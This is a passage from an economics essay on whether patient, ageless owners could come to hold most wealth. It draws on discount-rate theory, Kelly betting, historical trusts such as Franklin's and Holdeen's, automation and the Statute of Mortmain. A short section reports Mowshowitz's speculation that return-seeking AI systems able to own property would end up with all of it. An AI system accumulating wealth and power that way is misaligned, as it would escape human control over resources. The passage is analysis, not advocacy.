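Suen (2012) explains in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income* why the interest rate settles at the lowest discount rate. Without another reason to hold wealth, a household keeps a constant positive amount only when the interest rate equals its own discount rate. Suppose three households have discount rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, and the interest rate starts at 3 per cent. The third household keeps its wealth constant, but the other two save, so capital accumulates and the interest rate falls.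 At 2 per cent, the third household is running down its wealth and the second keeps its wealth constant, but the first is still saving. The interest rate stops falling only at 1 per cent, by which point the second household is also running down its wealth.

The most patient household ends up owning all the capital, but the other households still earn wages. Suppose there are 100 households with equal wages, and a third of all income goes to the owners of capital. The most patient household then receives about 34 per cent of total income, and the other 99 share the remaining 66 per cent. Most income would therefore still go to other people, unless automation greatly reduced the share paid as wages.

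The ban on debt protects those wages. In Bewley's economy, impatient households can pledge their future earnings, and they end up working entirely for their creditors. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* considers an intermediate case, where households can borrow against their next two periods of wages, and gives an example in which the economy cycles instead of settling down. How much a patient owner can eventually claim depends partly on how much of their future earnings other people can pledge.

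The drift towards the patient does not require markets. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, imagine a planner who divides a shared resource efficiently among people with different discount rates. Over time, the group's discount rate approaches the lowest rate among its members. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, likewise found that a group's discount rate declines over time under fairly ordinary assumptions, even if each member's rate is constant. With logarithmic utility, the group's rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by their spending. If two people have rates of 1 and 2 per cent and start with equal spending, the group's rate is 1.5 per cent at first, 1.27 per cent after a century and 1.05 per cent after three centuries.

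It is debatable whether the impatient have grounds for complaint. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, notes that if everyone starts with the same capital and earnings, nobody would prefer another household's lifetime plan to their own, since the impatient do more of their spending early. This argument is much weaker across generations of a family, because a child born into a poor family did not choose its great-grandparents' impatience.

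### What breaks the result

Economists have long regarded the conclusion as unrealistic, because many people with different degrees of patience own some wealth. They have found several ways to avoid it, some of which would do little to hold back an ageless agent.

In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, people die at random, and each heir inherits the fortune but draws a new discount factor, which sets how patient they are, from the same distribution. Patient people build up wealth for as long as they live, but their heirs are on average less patient and tend to spend it. The economy settles into a stable spread of wealth in which no type owns everything. If a patient heir's fortune grows one percentage point a year faster than others for 30 years, its relative size increases by only about 35 per cent, and the next heir may undo this gain.

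Andolfatto and Redekop state that the savers in their model cannot accumulate wealth indefinitely because their lives are finite. (The model also caps individual wealth, but only for technical reasons.) Mortality would not limit an ageless owner with a constant discount rate, or a dynasty that could somehow fix the patience of its heirs. This explanation of why no type of person takes over when everyone is mortal makes long life and stable values look more important.

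New entrants are a more general obstacle. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy in which everyone lives for ever but new people keep arriving without any wealth, and existing households do not provide for them. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient agents own everything or less patient ones hold capital too. The second outcome probably occurs because existing fortunes must keep growing to keep wealth per head constant as newcomers arrive. The interest rate then stays above the lowest discount rate, so less patient agents can find saving worthwhile too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

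Patience may also depend on wealth. The economists Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey assumed in 1984 that people become less patient as they get richer. Poor households then save and rich ones spend until each household's discount rate equals the interest rate, so households with different tastes can all keep some wealth. An agent could have such preferences and still have stable values, because the rule linking its patience to its wealth would never change, but its wealth would stop growing at some point.

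The evidence for this assumption is poor, though. Andolfatto and Redekop see no tendency for people to accumulate less as they grow wealthier. Hayashi describes the opposite pattern, in which the rich are more patient, as empirically natural, and models that assume it tend to widen the wealth gap between households. In Hayashi's own model, households can spend money on becoming more patient, for instance through education. Those that start with enough wealth and patience invest in both and keep growing richer and more patient. The others let their patience decay, save less and end up with nothing, so households again divide into two classes.

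Ramsey's version already included satiation. A family at bliss has no use for more income, so every family with a discount rate below the interest rate can reach bliss, and the thrifty class can have many members. A single winner appears only when extra spending is always worth something, which depends on the agent's goals. Someone who wants a comfortable life will stop saving long before owning the world, whereas a church that wants to convert everybody, or a founder who wants to fill the world with monuments, may never run out of uses for money.

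Suen considers people who like wealth for its own sake, perhaps because of the status it brings. They hold some wealth even when the interest rate is below their discount rate, so people with different degrees of patience can all stay wealthy. Once Suen adds investment in education, the model produces patterns of wealth and income inequality very close to those in the United States.

Suen also lists exceptions that other economists have found. One is progressive taxation. As a patient household gets richer, its tax rate rises until its after-tax return equals its discount rate. If capital earns 4 per cent before tax, a household with a discount rate of 1 per cent stops getting richer when its tax rate on extra income reaches 75 per cent, and one with a discount rate of 3 per cent stops at 25 per cent. Another exception arises when households realise that their own saving lowers the interest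 rate. This matters particularly here because an owner of half the world's capital would almost certainly notice that effect.

If others share the agent's goals, they can take advantage of its patience. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) studies funders who care about the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient funder spends nothing at first and the impatient one spends nothing later. The impatient funder can therefore spend its money on the early years, which it cares about most. The patient funder ends up with the larger fortune, but it has to pay for all the later years itself.

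### Beliefs and risk

So far we have assumed that every investor earns the same return. In practice, returns depend on which risks an investor takes, and a patient agent that invests badly can lose more than it gains by waiting.

The simplest case is the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Betting everything on heads each time gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler is ruined at the first tails. Kelly's rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which here means betting 20 per cent of it each time. The gambler's long-run growth is then about 2 per cent a round, compared with 0.9 per cent for a gambler who bets only 5 per cent. A gambler who bets 50 per cent loses about 3.3 per cent a round in the long run, even though the average wealth of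 all such gamblers rises by 10 per cent a round, because a tiny number of them become extremely rich.

If the betting goes on long enough, someone who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly overtake anyone who bets a different fixed fraction. An agent that hopes to compound its wealth for a thousand years should therefore be wary of maximising its average return, because a strategy with a high average return can still lead to near-certain ruin.

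Markets are more complicated than coin tosses because each investor's purchases affect the prices that others pay. *Evolutionary Finance* (Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2008) surveys research on how investment strategies compete under these conditions. A central question is whether markets gradually move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. Early work suggested that they might not. If everybody saves the same fraction of their wealth, investors close to the Kelly rule win, and someone with accurate beliefs can lose by investing too cautiously. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni showed that the answer changes when investors choose how much to save, because a cautious investor with accurate beliefs can make up for a lower return by saving more.

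Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, generalized the result. They assume complete markets, in which people can insure against every possible event, and an economy that does not grow without limit. Whether someone's share vanishes then depends only on their discount factor and their beliefs. If two people differ in only one of these, the more patient one or the one with more accurate beliefs wins. Among equally patient people who learn from experience, those with less to learn have an advantage. Having more to learn is a milder handicap than impatience, because its effect grows only as a power of time, while the effect of impatience compounds.

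In a growing economy, curvature matters as well. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combines the factors into a "survival index", and only an investor with the lowest index survives in the long run. In a simple version, the index is

ρ + ηg + e²/2

Here g is the economy's long-run growth rate, and e is the investor's error about average growth divided by the standard deviation of yearly growth.

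Under the formula, a small forecasting error can cancel out the advantage of patience. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, an investor who misjudges the average by half a percentage point adds about 1 percentage point to its index, as much as the entire advantage in the worked example.

A perfectly patient agent can even lose to a less patient one. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and two agents have accurate beliefs. The patient agent has ρ = 0 and η = 2, which gives it an index of 4 per cent. Its rival has ρ = 1 per cent and η = 1, which gives it an index of 3 per cent. Ignoring risk, the interest rate settles at 3 per cent. At that rate, the rival's spending grows by 2 per cent a year, as fast as the economy. By the growth rule, the patient agent's spending grows by only 3/2 = 1.5 per cent, so its share shrinks. The patient agent gives future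 benefits their full weight, but it expects to be richer later and sees less need for extra money then.

Patience can also make up for poor investing. Easley and Yang studied loss-averse investors, whom losses hurt more than equal gains please. Such investors may slowly lose their share of wealth, but they can survive and affect prices indefinitely if they are more patient than other investors.

These results apply to ideal markets, and even there they are weaker than they may seem. Blume and Easley later found that an investor can meet the survival conditions they and Sandroni had identified and still not survive. In their 2006 article, they found that incomplete markets, where people cannot insure against some events, may not favour accurate beliefs at all, and that attitudes to risk can affect who survives in them. Real markets are incomplete. An agent with a thousand-year plan, for example,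 would find very few insurers willing to cover a revolution centuries from now.

### Have interest rates recorded the rise of the patient?

If patient people gain on impatient ones, interest rates should fall over long periods, and they have. Stefanski and Trew report that the global real (after-inflation) interest rate fell from 11 or 12 per cent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 per cent today. The return on land in England fell from about 10 per cent in the thirteenth century to 1 or 2 per cent.

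Economic growth does not explain the fall in interest rates. With logarithmic utility, the interest rate in a settled economy is roughly the growth rate plus the discount rate. Growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then increased, which should have pushed interest rates up. *Patience Breeds Interest* (Stefanski and Trew, 2019), an earlier version of the research, also considers risk. A falling risk of default could explain why Babylonian loans were cheaper than Sumerian ones, but it is less convincing for land in medieval England, which was already a very safe investment.

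Stefanski and Trew propose that the population became more patient because children take after their parents and patient parents have more children, partly because children are a way of providing for the future. In their model, each dynasty's share of the population is proportional to its starting share multiplied by β^t, where β is its discount factor for a 25-year generation and t is the number of generations. A dynasty with β = 0.5 grows by a factor of 10^28 relative to one with β = 0.05 over the 28 generations from 1300 to 2000.

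The model was fitted to modern measurements of patience and run backwards. It produces a fall of nine percentage points in the interest rate since 1300, compared with nearly eleven in the historical data. A version with only one dynasty, where selection cannot happen, produces a fall of less than two points.

The model's fit is impressive, but its medieval distribution of patience is inferred from modern surveys and experiments, because nobody measured patience in 1300. Evidence for the link between patience and family size is also limited. It comes from recent studies in Bangladesh and Indian villages and of Germans who rated their own patience. Others have suggested that wealth makes people patient, rather than patience making them wealthy. Stefanski and Trew reply that interest rates were falling for centuries before incomes began rising quickly.

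If the model is right, selection for patience happens, but slowly, and being more patient than most people brings only temporary success. In the model, the least patient group made up about 90 per cent of the population in 1300. By 1600 the next least patient group made up more than 90 per cent, but it then declined as still more patient dynasties grew. By the model's formula, the average discount factor rose from 7 per cent of its upper limit in 1300 to 37 per cent in 2000, and would reach only 79 per cent by the year 6100.

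An ageless agent's lead would shrink as everyone else became more patient. If savers in 1300 had a discount rate of about 11 per cent, the spending of an owner with a rate of 1 per cent would have grown ten percentage points a year faster than theirs. It could have risen from a millionth of everyone else's combined spending to the same level in about 140 years. Nobody achieved this, so either large fortunes could not earn such returns safely for that long, or no owner stayed that patient.

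## Why old fortunes and trusts have not come to own the economy

People have lent money at interest for thousands of years, so if patience were enough, some ancient saver's fortune should by now make up a large part of the world's wealth, but none does. Robin Hanson works through an extreme case in *For Discount Rates*, on Overcoming Bias. Money invested at 2 per cent a year for 12,000 years grows about 10^103-fold. Even with only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anybody will be there to receive it, the expected return is a googol, or 10^100, for each unit invested. Hanson concluded that almost nobody cares about people in the far future, since investing would be such an easy way to help them.

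The risk of losing the money does not defeat this argument by itself. Hanson's 1 in 1,000 chance implies an annual risk of loss of about 0.06 per cent, which is very optimistic. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the chance of lasting 12,000 years is only about 4 in 10^53, but the expected return is still around 10^51-fold because the money's growth rate exceeds the annual risk of loss.

The assumption that anything could keep paying 2 per cent is harder to defend. At that rate, each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would eventually have to be worth far more than today's world economy. Karnofsky's *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* restates the general point that economic growth cannot continue at its current level for another 10,000 years.

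A googol-fold return also does not necessarily make its owner powerful. A fund gains a larger share of the world's wealth only if it grows faster than everyone else's wealth, and Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 10* explains why that cannot last. A fund that earned 7.5 per cent in an economy growing at 3 per cent would go from a billionth of everyone else's wealth to parity in about 490 years. It might earn such returns while tiny, but could hardly do so once it made up a large part of the economy. However, this limit applies only when a fund is that large, and real fortunes have stopped gaining share long before then.

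### Franklin's two funds

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each, then about $4,444. For 200 years, the cities were to lend the money to young married craftsmen. After the first 100 years, each city was to spend three quarters of its fund on public improvements and let the rest grow for another 100 (Yenawine, 1995, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*).

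In the online discussion where Gwern criticises Hanson's sum, another participant quotes 1990 totals of $2.3 million for Franklin's Philadelphia fund and $5 million for his Boston fund. After inflation, the funds had grown 35-fold and 76-fold, or 1.8 and 2.2 per cent a year. Other sources give slightly lower totals. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* values the Philadelphia fund at $2 million, and Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* cites a newspaper report of about $4.5 million for Boston.

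Meanwhile, the yearly output of the United States rose from roughly $190 million to about $6 trillion before adjusting for inflation, a factor of more than 31,000. A fund that grew at the same rate would have held around $140 million in 1990. (A commenter in the same discussion gives $380 million, apparently based on American output in about 2009.) Relative to the economy, Boston's fund had therefore shrunk to about 1/28 of its original size and Philadelphia's to about 1/60.

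The planned spending explains some of this. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that the Philadelphia fund held $172,350 in 1907, when $133,076 of it went to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The remaining $39,274 then grew at nearly 5 per cent a year before inflation. If the city had kept all the money invested at the same returns, the fund would have grown about 150-fold instead of 35-fold. After inflation, that is 2.5 per cent a year, still well below the American economy's growth of almost 4 per cent.

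Most of the rest is due to population growth, from 3.9 million Americans in 1790 to 249 million in 1990. Each fund was initially worth about as much as 91 average Americans produced in a year. By the end, Philadelphia's was worth the yearly output of about 95 people and Boston's of about 207. Even after the payouts, Franklin's money had kept its value relative to an individual American's income, but it shrank relative to the whole economy because there were over 60 times as many Americans. The models of newcomers in the previous section work in much the same way.

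According to Yenawine, the funds were also worth less than Franklin had forecast, reaching a combined $6.5 million in 1991 instead of $36 million. His forecast would have required a return of about 5 per cent. The managers in both cities failed to keep lending to craftsmen, and Philanthropy Roundtable attributes part of the shortfall to the decline of the apprenticeship system the plan relied on.

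Following Franklin's wishes may have reduced the return on his bequest to Philadelphia. *The power of term term compounding* (2015), a post by the investment firm Alpha Architect, puts the yearly growth before inflation at 3.1 per cent for Philadelphia and 3.6 per cent for Boston. It suggests that Philadelphia earned less partly because it lent to individuals, trying to honour the spirit of the bequest, while Boston tried to maximise returns. After 200 years, the difference of half a percentage point had made Boston's fund two and a half times as large as Philadelphia's.

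### Burt's heirs and Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber baron, tried to keep his fortune away from his immediate family. He died in 1919, and his will held back most of the money until 21 years after the last grandchild born in his lifetime had died. CBS News' *Millionaire's heirs get inheritance after 92 yrs* reports that Burt was once among the eight richest Americans and that twelve heirs shared $100 million to $110 million in 2011.

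The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011), a discussion among law professors and their readers, puts the estate's value at Burt's death between $40 million and $90 million. Gwern calculates that the estate lost about 75 per cent of its value after inflation, falling from the equivalent of $400 million to about $100 million. A reader of The Faculty Lounge converts $40 million into about $500 million of 2011 money, which makes the loss nearly 80 per cent. If Burt had $90 million, the loss was about 90 per cent. To keep its share of American output, even a fortune of $40 million, the lowest estimate, would have had to grow to roughly $8 billion.

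Bad investment explains only part of the loss. The estate may have owed a large federal estate tax bill, under a tax Congress introduced in 1916. Carlson reports in *The Michigan tycoon who made his descendants wait 92 years to inherit* that Burt's family challenged the will and won some of the money connected with his Minnesota holdings. But even if taxes and settlements took half the fortune at the start, the other half would, on Gwern's figures, still have lost half its real value while the American economy grew enormously.

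The lawyers disagreed about whom to blame. Bridget Crawford thought the bankers and lawyers who collected fees had gained the most. A yearly fee of 1 per cent leaves a fortune 60 per cent smaller after 92 years than it would have been without the fee. Alfred Brophy guessed that the trustees had held mostly bonds and shares in a declining family business, as cautious trustees of the time might have, and he warned against judging them with hindsight. Without the trust's yearly accounts, we can't tell how much the fees and the investments each mattered.

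Jonathan Holdeen's trusts failed for a different reason. Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted government to be funded by investments instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts for Pennsylvania, meant to last 500 to 1,000 years. Mises Wire reports that he modeled them on Franklin's plan.

The trusts paid out very little at first. In one meant to last 500 years, the trustees were to give away 1/500 of the income after the first year and reinvest the rest. The share given away would rise by 1/500 each year until it reached the whole income. Over its full term, such a trust grows about as much as a fund that reinvests all its income for half as long. At a 4 per cent return, a 500-year trust would grow roughly 20,000-fold and a 1,000-year trust nearly 400 million-fold.

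A court stopped Holdeen's experiment after about three decades, when the trusts were worth over $12 million by one estimate. In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed with a lower court that holding back income for so long was unreasonable and against public policy. The accumulated money went to the Unitarian Universalist Association, a religious body that Holdeen had named to receive whatever the trusts could not lawfully keep.

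By then nobody in court was defending the whole plan. This is a weakness of any plan that rewards people who won't be born for several centuries, because they can't yet fight for it. Pennsylvania, which stood to gain an immense fortune in the distant future, argued over who should get the money that had already built up. The trustees, Holdeen's own son and daughter, wanted to shorten the accumulation period.

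### What makes a fortune shrink

An owner who never died would avoid some of these losses but would still face others. Suppose a family earns 6 per cent a year after inflation in an economy that grows at 3 per cent. The following losses are illustrative, but none is extreme:

| Cause | Assumption | Yearly loss | Would an ageless owner avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2% of wealth a year | 2 points | Only by choosing to spend less |
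| Fees | 1% of wealth a year | 1 point | No |
| Inheritance tax | 40% every 30 years | 1.7 points | Yes, unless the law changed |
| Division among heirs | Two heirs each, every 30 years | 2.3 points | Yes |

Spending and fees alone use up the entire margin by which the family's returns exceed economic growth. With inheritance tax as well, the family's share of the economy falls by more than 80 per cent in a century. The heirs also divide the fortune, so each one's share of the economy is about 98 per cent smaller than the family's original share. Burt's estate, for example, was worth over $100 million, but one of the twelve heirs, a 19-year-old, stood to receive under $3 million.

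An ageless owner with the same habits would keep a constant share. If it cut its spending from 2 per cent of its wealth a year to 1 per cent, its share would grow about 2.7-fold each century. Long life would therefore make a large difference here, mostly by avoiding the taxes and divisions that occur at death. A trust can also avoid division, but it has to pay its trustees, and its founder cannot correct their mistakes after death.

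Many rich families once held most of their wealth in one business or one region. Poor diversification slows the growth of wealth by an amount that depends on how much returns vary. Over a long period, wealth compounds at roughly the average yearly return minus half the variance of those returns. If a single company's returns have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the owner's wealth grows about 8 points a year slower than the average return. For a broad index with a standard deviation of 16 points, the gap is about 1.3 points. A family can therefore own a company with a high average return and still expect to fall behind.

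In a podcast recorded in June 2026 with the economists Philip Trammell and Alex Imas, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested that one reason the Rockefellers' descendants don't control everything is that, before index funds, there was no easy way to buy a bit of everything. He said that most of the value created over the past century came from a small fraction of the economy that existed at its start, so a family that missed that fraction would have stagnated. Patel thought the heirs might have been trillionaires if the family had kept up with economic growth. But to increase their share of all wealth, they would also have had to reinvest more of their income than other owners did.

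Returns also fall as the total amount of capital grows. This may explain why owners as a group have not taken an ever larger share of national income from workers, but it doesn't explain why one family falls behind another, because it affects all owners.

### Capital, labour and full automation

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless wars, reckless heirs or redistribution interrupt the process. He reasoned that the rich save more, and that they earn higher returns because they can hire better managers. Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that Piketty was wrong about the past but would probably be right about an economy in which machines could do all the work.

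Their argument starts from how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. In a standard model where σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to

(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Accumulating capital reduces its owners' share of income if σ is below 1 and raises it if σ is above 1.

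Suppose capital earns a third of national income, σ is 0.5, and capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same. Output rises by 20 per cent and wages by 44 per cent, but income from capital falls by 28 per cent, so the owners' share drops from a third to a fifth. With σ at 2, the same doubling would raise their share to 41 per cent, and ten doublings would raise it to about 94 per cent.

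Trammell and Patel compare the first case to oases in a desert. Someone who digs a new well earns more from selling water, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they become poorer. Similarly, a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Capital accumulation by the rich has therefore tended to correct itself by lowering interest rates and raising wages.

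There is good evidence that σ has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this result robust, at least for the United States. Among countries with similar technology, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, as expected if labour is the bottleneck. In Piketty's favour, Britain and France had less capital in the middle of the twentieth century, yet capital's share of income fell instead of rising. But governments regulated capital heavily in that period, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the pattern reverses after adjustments for depreciation, prices and housing.

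The fall in interest rates as capital accumulates explains the limits on capital's share of income better than the limits on one owner's share of capital. Patient and impatient owners both earn less, but the patient owner's share of capital can still grow relative to the other's. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that very concentrated ownership would be politically worrying even if capital earned a small part of national income.

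Labour has also helped to limit old fortunes' share of the economy by creating new fortunes. Most people save out of their wages, and some of them start firms. Much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand rapidly, largely by taking customers from older ones. The founders and early employees of these new firms get rich, so the richest investors of the past don't capture all the gains.

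Full automation would remove both checks. Trammell and Patel use the term for an economy in which machines can make everything people value, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, even for high wages, but production would not need them. Since robots would stay useful as they multiplied, capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent. Machines would also do the work of entrepreneurs, and those machines would already have owners.

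Once nearly all income came from capital, income inequality would rise sharply even if nobody saved more than anyone else. Income would be about as unequal as ownership of the most productive capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach perhaps 0.95, while the highest recorded for any country is 0.63. Differences in saving and returns would push it up further.

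In their account, almost everything would eventually belong to people who:

- start out richest;
- are most patient, or save as if they were;
- invest in a way close to the Kelly rule, which balances growth against the risk of ruin;
- are most willing and able to bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

Trammell and Patel think that fortunes have stayed limited partly because an heir periodically squanders them. In an automated economy, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back, so they expect owners to invest more in restricting how their descendants use the money, as a substitute for stable values. Trusts already do this. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan 2023) describes perpetual family trusts as growing rapidly, in part because many American states have abolished the rule that limited how long they could last. Foundations would also benefit from high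 returns. American ones usually have to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but if capital earned 30 per cent, they could obey that rule and still grow by 25 per cent.

Automation would help a patient saver overtake richer rivals sooner only if those rivals spend a good part of their extra income instead of reinvesting it. Suppose one owner reinvests 90 per cent of income and another reinvests 80 per cent. When capital earns 5 per cent, the first owner's wealth grows half a percentage point a year faster, and when it earns 30 per cent, three points faster. Starting from a millionth of the other's wealth, the first owner would need about 2,800 years to catch up at the lower return and 460 at the higher. But the two owners in the previous section's worked example spend 1 and 2 per cent of their wealth whatever it earns, so the difference in their growth rates would stay at one point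 and automation would not shorten the wait.

### Two replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI might raise capital's share of income but calls a share of 100 per cent a "knife-edge". It would require either that capital replace labour perfectly, so that people have no comparative advantage in anything, or that capital grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the next machine always earns enough to cover depreciation and reward savers for waiting, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land or energy could stop this growth, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

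Rapid progress could make that more likely by making machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht gives the example of equipment that loses 30 per cent of its value a year. If savers also want 3 per cent for waiting, a new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year to be worth buying. That is a high return, but machines become obsolete partly because new ones get cheaper, so an owner whose robot has lost 30 per cent of its value can also buy the next one for less.

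Whether capital's share of income settles at 80 or 100 per cent makes little difference to whether a patient owner could come to dominate. In the earlier example of 100 households with equal wages, an 80 per cent share would give the household that owned all the capital about 80 per cent of total income, instead of 34 per cent.

Albrecht's model also leaves out the differences between savers. Households in general stop supplying capital when returns fall below the rate they require, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation. An ageless owner with a discount rate of 1 per cent would keep saving after everyone else had stopped, like the most patient household in Suen's example.

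Albrecht's argument may matter more for what governments could do about inequality. Trammell and Patel think that, with full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit it. Albrecht replies that even if every country imposed the tax, savers would respond by building less capital, which would lower wages for as long as labour still mattered. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but think this is worth accepting if the aim is to limit inequality.

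In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this exchange about how easily capital substitutes for labour irrelevant, because the original essay assumes that capital has fully replaced labour. Mowshowitz thinks the essay's conclusion follows obviously from its premises but doubts several premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people would go on owning the capital. With highly capable AI, the best returns would go to the AI systems that somebody had told to seek them. Mowshowitz expects that if such systems could own property, they would end up with all of it.

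That would change the winners without changing the process much. An AI system that reinvested nearly everything and never died would have the last three of the four traits Trammell and Patel list, and might soon acquire the first. Mowshowitz finds it funny that they name charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but leave out AI systems.

Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone would respect property rights on such a scale, as does the technology writer Ben Thompson. If medicine had ended ageing by then, the human owners might not die either. Trammell and Patel's proposed tax on large inheritances would then raise very little, because there would be few inheritances to tax.

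### Do a few insatiable owners suffice?

In the June 2026 discussion, Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, questioned whether people would want to accumulate wealth forever. He said the great industrialists built up capital and then spent it, on libraries for example. They largely wanted admiration, and each further purchase satisfied them less. If owners had enough of what capital can produce, returns on capital would fall and they would have less reason to invest.

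They might also spend more of their money on other people's work. In experiments by Imas, participants who paid real money for art prints valued a unique print far more if a person had made it than if an AI system had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell considerably, while that of the AI print stayed the same. Imas takes this to mean that buyers want a connection with the artist. If people value human involvement in many services in a similar way, they could keep earning wages even under very advanced automation.

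Trammell replied that the average person's tastes might not matter in the long run. Someone who can always find another use for capital has more reason to save than someone who already has all they want. If both earn the same return, the first eventually owns most of the wealth, and the economy's spending largely reflects that person's tastes. If that person wants robots and spacecraft more than human company, little of that spending will go to wages.

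Such people need not be greedy in the ordinary sense. Trammell mentioned people who want religious or political influence, and utilitarians who would use almost unlimited resources to create happy beings. Patel pointed to Mark Zuckerberg, who could withdraw and spend far more of his wealth but prefers to let Meta invest it. Neither example shows that the desire to accumulate lasts for centuries, since a founder who reinvests at 40 may well give the money away at 80.

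Imas observed that everybody dies, but Patel left open whether that would remain true. Imas agreed that Patel's argument would be correct if an owner had an intrinsic desire to accumulate, though he thought preferences do not usually work that way. He had no answer to the suggestion that a couple of exceptions would be enough. Trammell said that such exceptions have always existed, but that "dissipation shocks", in which heirs squander the money or foundations spend it, have kept them from taking over.

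If one generation in three squanders a family's fortune, and generations last 30 years, the expected loss from these shocks is roughly 1.3 per cent of the family's wealth a year. That alone would cancel the one-point lead of a patient owner over an impatient one. An ageless owner has no heirs to squander the money, but its expected loss would be the same if it had a one-in-three chance every 30 years of changing its mind and spending everything.

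## How states and laws have limited perpetual wealth

An owner that never dies and never squanders its money can still lose it to a government. Premise 5 is that other people, firms and governments do not stop the owner from growing. Rulers have dealt with owners that have no fixed lifespan for well over a thousand years, because temples, monasteries and churches can hold land for as long as they exist. The Church in medieval England is probably the closest match to the owner in the argument.

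### The dead hand in England

The Church held 26.5 per cent of England's cultivated land in 1086, when William the Conqueror surveyed the country, according to Catholic Answers' *Domesday Book*. In many places this probably meant a lord's right to certain services rather than full ownership.

Other landholders objected to the Church's land mainly because of how feudal tenure worked. A knight held his land from a lord, who might hold it from a greater lord or from the king. In return, the knight owed military service and various occasional dues. Kent Archaeological Society's *Inquisitiones Post Mortem* lists seven of these, including four that paid the lord mostly because tenants died:

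- relief, a fee the heir paid to take over the land;
- wardship, the lord's right to the income from the land while the heir was a child;
- marriage, the lord's right to choose the child's spouse, or to sell that choice;
- escheat, the return of the land to the lord if the tenant left no heir or committed a serious crime.

Suppose a knight's land yields £20 a year, and every 30 years a new heir takes over and pays the lord a relief of £5. If one heir in three is a child for the first ten years, and the lord takes the land's income during that time, he collects an average of about £72 every 30 years, or 12 per cent of what the land yields. If the knight gives the land to a monastery, these payments stop, because a monastery never dies, leaves no children and cannot be executed for a crime. Some tenants gave their land to a monastery and then rented it back, which freed them from their old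 lord's dues. A law from early in Henry III's reign, published in Durham University's *1 Henry III, c. 43*, banned this arrangement.

Edward I went further in 1279 with the Statute of Mortmain, whose name comes from the French for "dead hand". He complained in the text (translated in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*) that religious houses were depriving the realm of services needed for its defence and lords of their escheats. The statute banned any transfer that would put land into a dead hand. If a tenant broke it, the immediate lord had a year to seize the land. If that lord did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and so on up to the king, so each could profit from the carelessness of the lord below.

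The motives behind the statute were mixed. *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (Raban, 1982) describes decades of complaints from landlords who all feared the Church's influence and the loss of income, but whose problems differed in kind and scale. The ban soon became a licensing system. The king issued the first licence within six months, and later kings used licences to raise money. Before the Crown approved a gift, local officials had to find out whether it would harm the king or anyone else (The National Archives, *Chancery*).

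The Church still held 20 to 30 per cent of English land in 1436, according to figures that Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015) cite in *Monks, Gents and Industrialists*. Its share had hardly changed in 350 years, even though the Church did not die, canon law forbade it to sell land, and people kept giving it more. The licences may be part of the reason, but nearly 200 of those years had passed by 1279, and historians have questioned whether the Church was gaining land at a threatening rate even before then.

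Poor management is not an obvious explanation either. *Ora et Guberna*, a study of the Domesday data, finds that after the Norman Conquest, productive capacity grew faster on estates that passed to Benedictine monasteries than on those that passed to new secular lords. A more likely reason is that the Church spent most of its income on worship, buildings, alms and its own clergy. So although it had the long life the argument requires, it didn't save like Ramsey's most patient household.

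### The dissolution of the monasteries

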